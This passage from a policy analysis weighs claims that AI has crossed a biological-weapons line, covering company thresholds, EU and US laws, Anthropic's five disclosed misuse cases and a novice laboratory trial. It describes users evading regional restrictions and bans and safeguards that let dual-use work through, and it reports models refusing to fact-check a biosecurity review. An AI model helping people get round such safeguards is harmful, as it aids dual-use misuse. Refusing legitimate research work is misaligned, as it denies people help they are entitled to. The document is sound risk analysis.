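Panjabi's complaint that "nothing followed" is wrong about the companies' own thresholds. Anthropic switched on its stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold, though it had not established that it had. Two months later OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence the system could help a novice do severe harm.

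Both companies had written down a condition and the action they would take if they met it. These were triggers in Panjabi's sense. Both took the action when they thought they might have met the condition, a level of caution that a sceptic of self-regulation might not have predicted.

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold in the model's system card, the technical report it published with the model in September 2026. In November the company released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold. In his review *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that month, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that tests like Anthropic's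 would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

A company that wrongly assumes its model has crossed the lower threshold has to run classifiers and inconvenience some legitimate biologists, but it can still sell the model. The higher threshold calls for more expensive protections and perhaps a delay, so the company has a much stronger reason to conclude that the model falls short of it. A wrong answer there would also do the most damage. This doesn't suggest that Anthropic got Mythos 5.2 wrong, but it does mean that a company's good record at the lower threshold is weak evidence about how it will behave at the higher one.

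What survives of Panjabi's complaint is that each company writes the condition, judges whether it has met it, and can change it. All three have used or reserved the power to make changes:

- On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the launch would bring into force, so that it no longer had to withstand some insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.
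- Anthropic's original policy of 2023 committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The revision of February 2026 gave this up. As TIME reported that month, Anthropic now promises to delay only if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.
- OpenAI's 2025 version lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger.
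- Google DeepMind has said that whether it adopts the protocols in its framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

There is a decent argument for the last three. If one careful company stops alone, a rival with worse safeguards may release the same dangerous capability. Anthropic's difficulties with testing, which partly explain its revision, also seem to have been real. But a promise that lapses when competitors behave badly will tend to lapse when people most want it kept. Only an arrangement that also binds competitors can fix that, and no company can create one alone.

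The commercial stakes are also rising. According to Basu, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in a leaked prospectus for a share sale, while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Schatz asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for the largest share offerings in history would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price.

### Laws in Europe and the states

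The European Union has gone furthest in giving an outside body authority over AI developers. Its AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, is binding and includes duties on safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models, as China's state broadcaster noted (CGTN, 2026). The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a level that the leading models all exceed. Developers of such models have to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

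The Act doesn't define a dangerous biological capability, but a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 partly fills that gap. Companies may sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, though the Act still applies to it. Signatories must always examine four categories of risk, one of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They define tiers of risk for each category, decide which tiers are acceptable, and promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable.

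So even in Europe the company drafts the condition, but there it has to submit its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, and officials can disagree. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can therefore stop a release, but it has to decide case by case that a risk is serious enough, so the Act works more like a general duty backed by a strong regulator than like a trigger agreed in advance.

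California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes a lighter approach. It requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks. These include the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

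SB 53 is useful for Panjabi's purposes because it requires a company to follow the framework it has published, which lets the state's attorney general enforce safeguards that were previously voluntary. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore addresses undisclosed revisions and broken commitments, but not commitments that were too weak from the start. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that hopes to be worth $2 trillion. The law may have more effect through private lawsuits. Duball reports that plaintiffs suing OpenAI over a hack by its models have already cited it to argue that the incident's autonomous nature is no defence.

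New York nearly adopted a real trigger. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and the amended version dropped the ban and followed California's approach of published frameworks and incident reports. It does require companies to report incidents within 72 hours, creates an oversight office, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless Congress overrides state AI laws first, as the Senate draft would have done.

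### The June order and the export controls

The federal government has done more than the accord suggests. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, and Trump had shelved the order less than two weeks before he signed it (WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the order but told CGTN that the government also needed the power to block releases that threatened national security.

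Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The order itself disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the result amounts to one in practice.

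Officials can take a model off the market within days, although Panjabi writes as though Washington had only voluntary promises to rely on. But in June officials had no agreed condition for doing so. A developer that doesn't know what will lead the government to act can't test for it or prepare safeguards, and the public can't tell whether officials acted on danger, caution or a grudge. The framework under the June order may now contain such conditions. Goryachev, writing on a personal blog, dates its final version to early August and lists Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as participants. But as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information. A secret condition could still be a trigger if the companies and officials have agreed to it, but no one else could check whether they kept to it.

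None of the instruments combines a specific biological condition with an action that someone outside the company must take. The companies have set the most specific conditions, while the governments with the strongest powers have left theirs general or unpublished. In the table, "biological" includes chemical weapons where the original policy groups the two together. DNA order screening has its own rules and does not appear here.

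| Instrument | Condition | Required action | Who decides | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accord (September 2026) | The company finds an issue with its controls or models | Fix it and report to a board committee | The company | None |
| Warner's bill (blocked September 2026) | A planned release, or a safety incident | Give 45 days' access before release; report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department | Enforceable standards, but the bill never took effect |
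| Anthropic's policy, lower threshold | Significant help for people with basic training towards a known biological weapon | Classifiers against misuse and stronger security for the weights | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None in the policy; SB 53 applies |
| Anthropic's policy, higher threshold | Significant help for capable groups towards a novel and far more damaging weapon | Stronger protections, partly set out as public goals | The same two people | The same |
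| OpenAI's framework, High and Critical | Meaningful help for novices with a known threat; help for experts with a novel one, or a fully automated process | Safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | OpenAI's leadership, whom a board committee can overrule | None in the framework; SB 53 applies |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm | An approved safety case before general release | An internal governance body | None in the framework; SB 53 applies |
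| EU AI Act and code of practice | A model with systemic risk; under the code, a risk tier that the company has defined as unacceptable | Assess and reduce risks and report incidents; under the code, do not proceed | The company first, then the Commission | Up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on market access |
| California's SB 53 | A large developer's frontier model, or a critical safety incident | Publish and follow a framework; report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | The company writes the framework; the attorney general enforces it | Up to $1 million per violation |
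| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report within 72 hours | The company writes the framework; the state oversees and enforces it | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| June 2026 executive order | An advanced model nearing release | Give the government access up to 30 days before | The company chooses to take part; the government reviews | None |
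| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | None published | Withdraw the model | The Commerce Department | Civil and criminal penalties under export law |

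## The disclosed misuse cases and the claim that a line was crossed

Companies decide whether a model has reached a biological threshold mainly by testing it, but tests can only suggest how a model might help someone. In September 2026 Anthropic published evidence of actual use, describing what particular scientists had been doing with its Claude models. The evidence appeared in a long report on misuse that also covered fraud and attempts by rival companies to copy Claude. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had publicly shared such evidence about biological weapons before.

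Panjabi relies on this disclosure, Bill Gates's warning and the appeal to the UN Security Council when he complains that nothing followed.

### The five cases

Anthropic described five cases in which people used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It dated four of them to May 2026 and gave no date for the other. It banned the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the first case, it also shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI companies affected.

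The users had bypassed the restrictions that keep Claude out of certain countries. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions because the people involved are working scientists and exposure might endanger them. It wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

| Case | What the user wanted from Claude | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help with a grant application for virus research at a military institute | Blocked the requests, but the operator behind them regained access after a ban |
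| 2 | Several weeks of help with bird flu research | Confined the work to the weakest models |
| 3 | A complete grant application for other virus research | Did not block it |
| 4 | Computer-based work on toxins, with a stated medical purpose | Largely did not block it |
| 5 | Computer-based work on toxins for a national research programme | Largely did not block it |

The five cases don't show how common such work is, because Anthropic picked them as illustrations. Anthropic gave a better sense of proportion by describing a search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. Most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

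Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account, and the company has something to gain from it. It uses the cases to argue that companies should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users, which is roughly how it now sells Mythos 5.2. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press that month that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules. But a company that only wanted to look good would probably have left out the banned operator who came back and the three cases that its safeguards mostly let through.

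### The bird flu researcher

Panjabi singles out the second case. He points out that H5N1 does not yet spread efficiently between people. Such spread was the line his team watched for in 2023, and he adds, "Someone was asking an AI model how it gets crossed."

Panjabi's description of the case is fair about the subject of the research but misleading about the help the AI gave. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class. Anthropic judged that neither model could do expert-level biology and that they had provided "primarily clerical assistance" with analysing data and planning studies. Panjabi mentions none of this, although the question he prefers to ask is what the AI could and could not help the person do.

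Anthropic was assessing its own product, and "clerical" understates help with designing a study. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with the models, so presumably found them useful. But an assistant can save a trained scientist a lot of time without supplying expertise the scientist lacks.

Panjabi also writes that roughly half of human H5N1 cases are fatal, but he leaves out the word "confirmed" from Anthropic's phrase "confirmed human cases". The omission matters because mild infections that nobody tests for aren't counted.

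The case also fits badly with Panjabi's argument about physical barriers, because the researcher worked in a credible institution and probably had access to virus samples before using the AI. Although Panjabi gives this case the most attention, it would have set off none of his three triggers. No novice was doing an expert's work, Anthropic reported no order for an AI-generated sequence, and nothing suggested that the work now needed less hands-on experience.

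The third case shows more about what a strong model can do for a scientist. Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans. The application only proposed experiments, and Anthropic does not say whether it was any good. Still, research institutions normally expect experienced scientists to do this work, and the classifiers did not block it, partly because the application's stated focus was benign.

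### Why intent is hard to judge

If a vaccine researcher and an attacker are equally likely to ask a question, the question is no evidence of which one is asking. Gates made a similar complaint on NBC's *Meet the Press*, saying "I wish it was easier to distinguish good intent" from bad (Reyes, 2026, *AI could be used to kill 1 billion people, Bill Gates warns*).

A company therefore has to look for other clues. In the first case, the classifier had already blocked the requests, but Anthropic investigated further because the application appeared to come from civilian researchers and named a military institute as the work site. That is a reason for suspicion, though armed forces also fund vaccine research to protect their troops.

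The users hid their locations, but this is weaker evidence of bad intent than it seems. In the bird flu case, Anthropic took it as a sign that the researcher knew to stay covert. But anyone who wants to use Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it has to hide their location, even for harmless research. The people doing ordinary science among those 35 research efforts presumably did so too. In the fifth case, the researcher asked Claude to keep some descriptions vague in progress reports for the national programme. This could have been meant to hide a weapons project or to protect unpublished results.

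Scientists sometimes don't know that their own work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work, so they would have passed even a perfect lie detector test about their intentions.

Bad intent is also rare, so even an accurate classifier would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 biologists use a model and ten of them mean harm. A classifier that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would flag about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users would be dangerous. A real classifier would probably do worse when both groups ask the same things.

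Anthropic could tighten its classifiers, but they would then block more medical work. It built them mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, and says it deliberately allowed the toxin work because new compounds of that sort may become treatments. Gates thinks the filters on Anthropic's newest models are already too strict. *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reports his complaint that users who ask about cancer get sent to smaller models.

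Anthropic would rather vet users than their questions, through access programmes that check a user's identity and institution, and records that let investigators look back over an account. This would probably work well against impostors, but it would do less about a real scientist at a real institute with a state sponsor, which describes several of the people in these cases. Whether they got access would depend on which governments and institutes the company trusts.

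Anthropic also warned that the bird flu research could lead to a damaging laboratory accident, even if no one intended harm.

### What an account ban can achieve

A ban cuts a user off from one company's models until the user finds another way in. The user loses time, and the investigation may give governments information they would not otherwise have. In the first case, the operator regained access within days of the May ban. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit its results.

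A ban does not affect the laboratory, the samples in its freezer or what the scientist has already learned. The bird flu researcher had several weeks of help before the company acted. A ban also does not affect other companies' models or models with public weights, which people can run on their own computers without an account. Constantin reported that Gates told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein that anyone can take an open-source model and switch off its monitoring.

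Anthropic says it banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its regional restrictions. That made the decision easy, because the company didn't have to work out what the research was for. If the same scientists had worked in Boston, Anthropic would have had to decide whether the research itself was unacceptable. Its classifiers had let most of it pass. The bans are therefore weak evidence of how the company would treat similar work by a legitimate customer.

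There is also a case for waiting before banning an account. Anthropic argues that AI companies now see things that governments can't, because researchers disclose secrets when they ask for help. Once the company closes an account, it stops learning from it. Police tapping a telephone face the same choice, but they answer to courts and superiors for it.

### Gates on designing a weapon

Gates used much stronger language than Anthropic. On 27 September he said that AI was "certainly powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths". Two days later he told Klein that AI's ability to "empower a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions" "exists today". Osmonbekov (2026) quoted both remarks in *'A billion deaths'* and noted that in 2023 Gates had called the risks of AI "real but manageable".

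According to Constantin, Panjabi argued that only nation states used to be able to design a new pathogen, and that AI now lets small groups do it too. He dated the change to early 2026. He supported a parallel claim about cyberattacks with the example of models that find security bugs in code people had been checking for more than 20 years. Neither Constantin nor Osmonbekov reports that he cited a test or incident for the biology claim.

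The reasoning is about designing a pathogen, but the conclusion is about killing hundreds of millions of people, which would also require someone to make the pathogen and release it. When Panjabi agrees with Gates, he narrows the claim to design without acknowledging the change.

A workable design is more useful to someone who is better able to complete the remaining steps. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI raises the chance of getting such a design from 1% to 50%. For a novice with a 1% chance of completing the remaining steps, the overall chance of success rises from 0.01% to 0.5%. For a well-equipped laboratory with a 60% chance of completing them, it rises from 0.6% to 30%. Both chances are multiplied by 50, but the laboratory gains 60 times as many percentage points. Novices would still matter if enough of them tried, since 200 attempts at 0.5% would produce one success on average.

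Much therefore depends on what Gates means by "small groups". A dozen trained people with a laboratory resemble the second example, and two angry amateurs resemble the first. If he means trained people with a laboratory, his warning could be right even if AI has not changed the physical barriers that reassure Panjabi. Experiments can test how much AI helps people at the bench, but neither man cites any.

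Gates wants the government to require monitoring in AI systems, with records that let the authorities see how people use them. Open-source models would have to run on platforms where governments could check that the safeguards were still in place. He returned to the subject in early December, when he asked the incoming Congress in an open letter to adopt a seven-step agenda in its first 100 days, according to Faisal (2026), in *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'*.

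### The exchange at the Security Council

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed the Security Council by video on 23 September. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026)). Amodei asked countries to start with narrow agreements that all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed a system for states to evaluate the most advanced models (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

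The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same meeting that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or constrain it with a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He had already taken this position in February, when he told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026), so it probably had little to do with biology.

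The two men may be closer on biological weapons than this suggests. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already forbids its member states to develop such weapons by any means, so a ban on using AI to develop them would add little to those states' legal obligations. But the convention lacks a system for verifying compliance. In September 2025, President Trump promised the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system" (Fluegel, 2025). The following month, the United States urged other countries in an official statement to join the effort.

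Amodei also wants verification, but of what AI models can do and whether countries keep their agreements about them. The US government has offered to use AI to monitor compliance with the convention, but it has rejected new international bodies to regulate AI. A compromise may be possible, perhaps by adding AI to the agenda of the convention's existing meetings.

Verification would again raise the problem of intent. The convention allows work on dangerous agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, so an inspector would have to ask what the research was for, as Anthropic did. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open-source models, which would leave companies with fewer accounts to ban.

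### The two readings Panjabi rejects

Judging by these cases, Panjabi is right to reject the claim that AI has made biological weapons frighteningly easy to get. The users were working scientists, several with state support, and Anthropic described no weapon and no attack. The company wrote that it did not consider the cases evidence of imminent threats made worse by Claude. A novice who had succeeded with AI's help would be much stronger evidence, but none of the five cases involved one. That is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic can see only its own users and publishes only some of what it finds.

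The other reading, that the safeguards worked, depends on what one expected of them. In the first two cases, the classifiers worked as Anthropic intended, blocking the grant application and keeping the bird flu researcher on weak models. In the other three, they mostly did not intervene, and in one of those a strong model did an hour of serious scientific work. A reader who wanted the safeguards to stop novices can be fairly satisfied, but one who wanted them to keep American AI out of other states' dual-use research should not be.

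The cases are weaker evidence than Panjabi implies for his view that AI crossed a line this year. In a more relevant passage of the same report, Anthropic wrote that its tests of 2025 models had clearly shown they were too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, and that it could no longer give this assurance about current models. Anthropic was admitting uncertainty about something that Gates states as fact.

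The cases are better evidence for a problem Panjabi doesn't list. Scientists with state backing are using American models in research that could be turned to harm, and an AI company may learn of it before any government does. His complaint that no one had agreed on a response is strongest here. Anthropic passed its findings in the first case to the authorities, but no public rule required it to, and none specifies what an agency must do with such a report or how quickly. A trigger for this would be fairly easy to write. It could require a company to tell a named agency within a fixed number of days of finding high-risk virus research by users who have hidden their location. It could also require the agency to decide by a set date whether to warn other AI companies or raise the matter with the government concerned.

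## Signs that AI is replacing expertise and laboratory experience

None of the users in Anthropic's five cases was a novice, so the cases are little help in assessing the signs Panjabi ties to expert judgment and hands-on experience. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published clear evidence that AI has replaced either. But the only large laboratory trial on the question used AI models from summer 2025, and models have improved a lot since then.

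### How to tell whether a barrier has fallen

Expert judgment is mainly knowing what to do. When an experiment fails, for example, a specialist can often tell which of a dozen possible causes to check first. Hands-on experience lets a person carry out the work well. A tennis coach can tell a beginner why the serve keeps hitting the net, but the beginner still has to practise for weeks to fix it.

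AI could reduce the need for expertise without reducing the need for laboratory experience, or the reverse. Chatbots work mainly with words, so they seem better suited to supplying judgment than manual skill, and a technician with practised hands and little theory might gain more from one than a complete beginner would. Laboratory work could also come to require less experience if machines did it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raised this possibility in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026). It thinks AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) may increasingly coordinate specialist tools and laboratory automation, which could make biological capabilities more accessible.

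Researchers could test whether AI can stand in for an expert's judgment by giving beginners harmless experiments that have gone wrong and counting how many they fix with and without AI. Specialists would have to attempt the same problems, because without that comparison the study could show that AI helps beginners but not that it makes up for the expertise they lack. The beginners would also have to question the AI themselves, because a specialist who did it for them would contribute judgment by knowing which details to mention.

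The natural way to measure whether AI is replacing hands-on experience is to compare how much practice people need to reach a fixed standard with and without it. If, to use invented figures, beginners normally need 400 hours at the bench but need only 300 with AI, then AI has reduced the experience needed by a quarter. Panjabi wants proof that AI has "substantially reduced" the experience needed but doesn't suggest a figure, so someone would have to decide beforehand whether a quarter is enough.

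### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind so far. The few earlier hands-on studies tended to be short or to have at most ten participants.

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half had backgrounds in biological subjects. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI chatbots as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use chatbots may also be keener or better at looking things up.

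From June to August 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together served as a proxy for dual-use laboratory work. Staff told them what to achieve but not how. Everyone received four hours of training in using chatbots before being randomly assigned to a group. The chatbot group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

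The people who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers had also registered their main measure before the trial began, so they couldn't switch afterwards to one that gave a more striking result.

That measure was the number of people who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with chatbots cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about two and a half times what it would otherwise be.

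The secondary results were a little more favourable to the chatbots:

- The chatbot group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant across all 153 people. Among the 128 who attended nearly every session, one was.
- People with chatbots tended to get further through the tasks, including ones they didn't finish.
- When the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that chatbots multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.
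- On one task the chatbot group succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

The last of these comes closest to what Panjabi means by reducing the experience needed, but it applies to one of five tasks. Hong and colleagues found no clear difference in speed on the core tasks as a whole.

Five people finished without AI. If one of them had been in the chatbot group, a journalist could have written a true and alarming story about a novice who had used AI to master dual-use laboratory work, even though the AI might have made no difference. Panjabi's sign about expert judgment refers to "someone" using AI in this way, so a single such story could appear to satisfy it. A careful version of the sign would require evidence of uplift.

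### How much the trial rules out

The organisers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to finish the core tasks. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial was too small to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if chatbots doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have about a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result. If chatbots tripled the odds, the chance would be 73%.

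These figures imply, roughly, that such a trial will find no significant effect about 95% of the time if chatbots have no effect, and 64% of the time if they double the odds of success. So a result like this is only about one and a half times as likely if chatbots have no effect as if they double the odds. Someone who thought both possibilities equally likely beforehand should still give the doubling a probability of about 40%. The same calculation for a tripling gives about 22%. The chatbot group finished slightly behind, which should lower both figures somewhat. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a modest effect and fairly good evidence against a large one.

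The work was in some ways easier than an attacker's, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, set the tasks separately and simplified some of them. But participants had only eight weeks, could not ask another person for help and were not allowed to study at home. Many made limited use of the chatbots, and 40% of that group never uploaded a picture. More training might have produced more uplift, although heavier users did no better on the one task where the researchers could check.

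The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. The Forum's member companies presumably preferred a result showing little uplift. But the funders had no authority over the design and the judges were blinded, so it is hard to see how the funders could have influenced the outcome.

A more serious limitation is the age of the models. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for most of the trial, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of 39.

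Researchers from RAND, a policy research institute, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, later reviewed the participants' conversations with the chatbots. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reported that the chatbots had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding people back. The 2026 models they examined no longer made several of the mistakes and coped better with badly written questions. The researchers concluded that a new trial could find more uplift, which is a reasonable forecast but still needs to be tested.

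### Tests on which AI beats the specialists

AI surpassed specialists on written tests some time ago. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, the model exceeded every expert score on the knowledge tests.

The newest results are for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions drawn from research and laboratory work, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. That was about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra's score. The newer model scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct step change in ability.

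These scores leave out questions that the models refused to answer, so they measure what a model knows, which may be far more than a member of the public can get out of it. While writing *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), a review of the field, Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, asked a team of AI agents to check its facts. Nearly every model refused because of the subject.

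Written tests can also include people. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues had novices answer biology questions on a computer, with and without AI. Those with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But they did worse than the AI alone, so they didn't make full use of its abilities.

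| Study | Who did the work | Result with AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | AI alone, on written questions | About 61% correct | 21.6% for experts |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | Novices using AI, on computer-based tasks | About 4.2 times as accurate | Novices without AI |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices using AI, in a laboratory | 5.2% finished the core tasks | 6.6% of novices without AI |

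Experienced people might gain more from AI than novices. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a written planning exercise with the model's help and 0.37 with the internet alone, although no plan was fully workable. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with experienced people. This is probably the most important gap in the evidence, because a good design is more useful to them than to novices.

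OpenAI has started trying tests that are closer to real research. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picked out two that match Panjabi's signs quite well. In the first, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. This tests the model's judgment on results it can't have read, but 21 are too few to support firm conclusions. In the second, a firm called Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone, using harmless organisms. A simulation is a cheap way to look for progress towards automated work, but it leaves out the kinds of real laboratory failure that its designers didn't think of.

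### Why a high score may not help a beginner

Specialists write the test questions, using the right terms and including the details that matter, which is already part of solving the problem. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details to mention.

Beginners are also bad at spotting wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra gets roughly four in ten of the virology questions wrong. A specialist will often notice an implausible answer and ask again, but a beginner may act on it and lose a week of work.

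These errors compound over a long project. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a project needs five correct decisions in a row and that a beginner simply follows the AI's advice. If the advice is right 60% of the time, all five decisions will be right in about 8% of projects. If the beginner also has a one in five chance of doing the practical work properly, the overall chance of success is about 1.6%. With a better model that is right 90% of the time, all five decisions will be right in about 59% of projects. The overall chance of success then rises to about 12%, more than seven times the earlier figure, even though the beginner's practical skills are unchanged.

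Real projects are more forgiving than this example because people can go back and correct mistakes. But the example shows why a disappointing trial of one generation of models is a poor guide to how the next will perform. It also shows that bad advice can conceal a weak practical barrier, or the other way round, until someone improves one of them.

Written tests are also weak warnings because models already beat the specialists. Another three points on a virology test would be unsurprising whether or not beginners had become more capable. In terms of the earlier pandemic example, such a result is only slightly more likely in a real emergency than in a false alarm. A new laboratory trial would be much better evidence of whether beginners had become more capable.

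### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The help that better chatbots could give beginners depends partly on how much laboratory skill people can put into words. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which RAND published on December 31, argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge and may create a false sense of security.

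The researchers examined the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, along with past efforts to document difficult virology procedures. From these they identified the elements that make a technical project succeed, which they think a language model can describe in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a test case in virology and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that AI could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

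The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can acquire difficult practical skills, but Brent and McKelvey chose a man who succeeded, and nobody knows how many others tried something similar and gave up. Their test of the models is weaker support, because they could ask informed questions and recognise good answers, and no novice tried to follow the guidance. In the Active Site trial, novices tried to follow guidance from newer models and finished the core tasks no more often than people without it.

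The argument that AI is not replacing expertise and laboratory experience rests largely on the history of weapons programmes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, describes a Soviet factory in Kazakhstan that received detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon designed in Russia. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three more years of experiments, and production took five years in all.

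Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, thinks that people who expect AI to supply tacit knowledge define it too narrowly, as tips that someone forgot to write down. She says it also includes habits that scientists don't know they have, and knowledge that belongs to a team and disappears when the team splits up. She also points out that an outsider who lacks basic skills can't judge whether an AI's instructions are right. *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on the site Second Thoughts, adds that finding instructions was never the hard part, because published instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been available for decades.

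The Soviet example is good evidence about large programmes that wanted a reliable weapon, but weaker evidence about a small group with smaller aims. The factory's staff also had no adviser they could consult at any hour about the problem in front of them, and the two sides disagree about whether such an adviser can substitute for working beside an expert.

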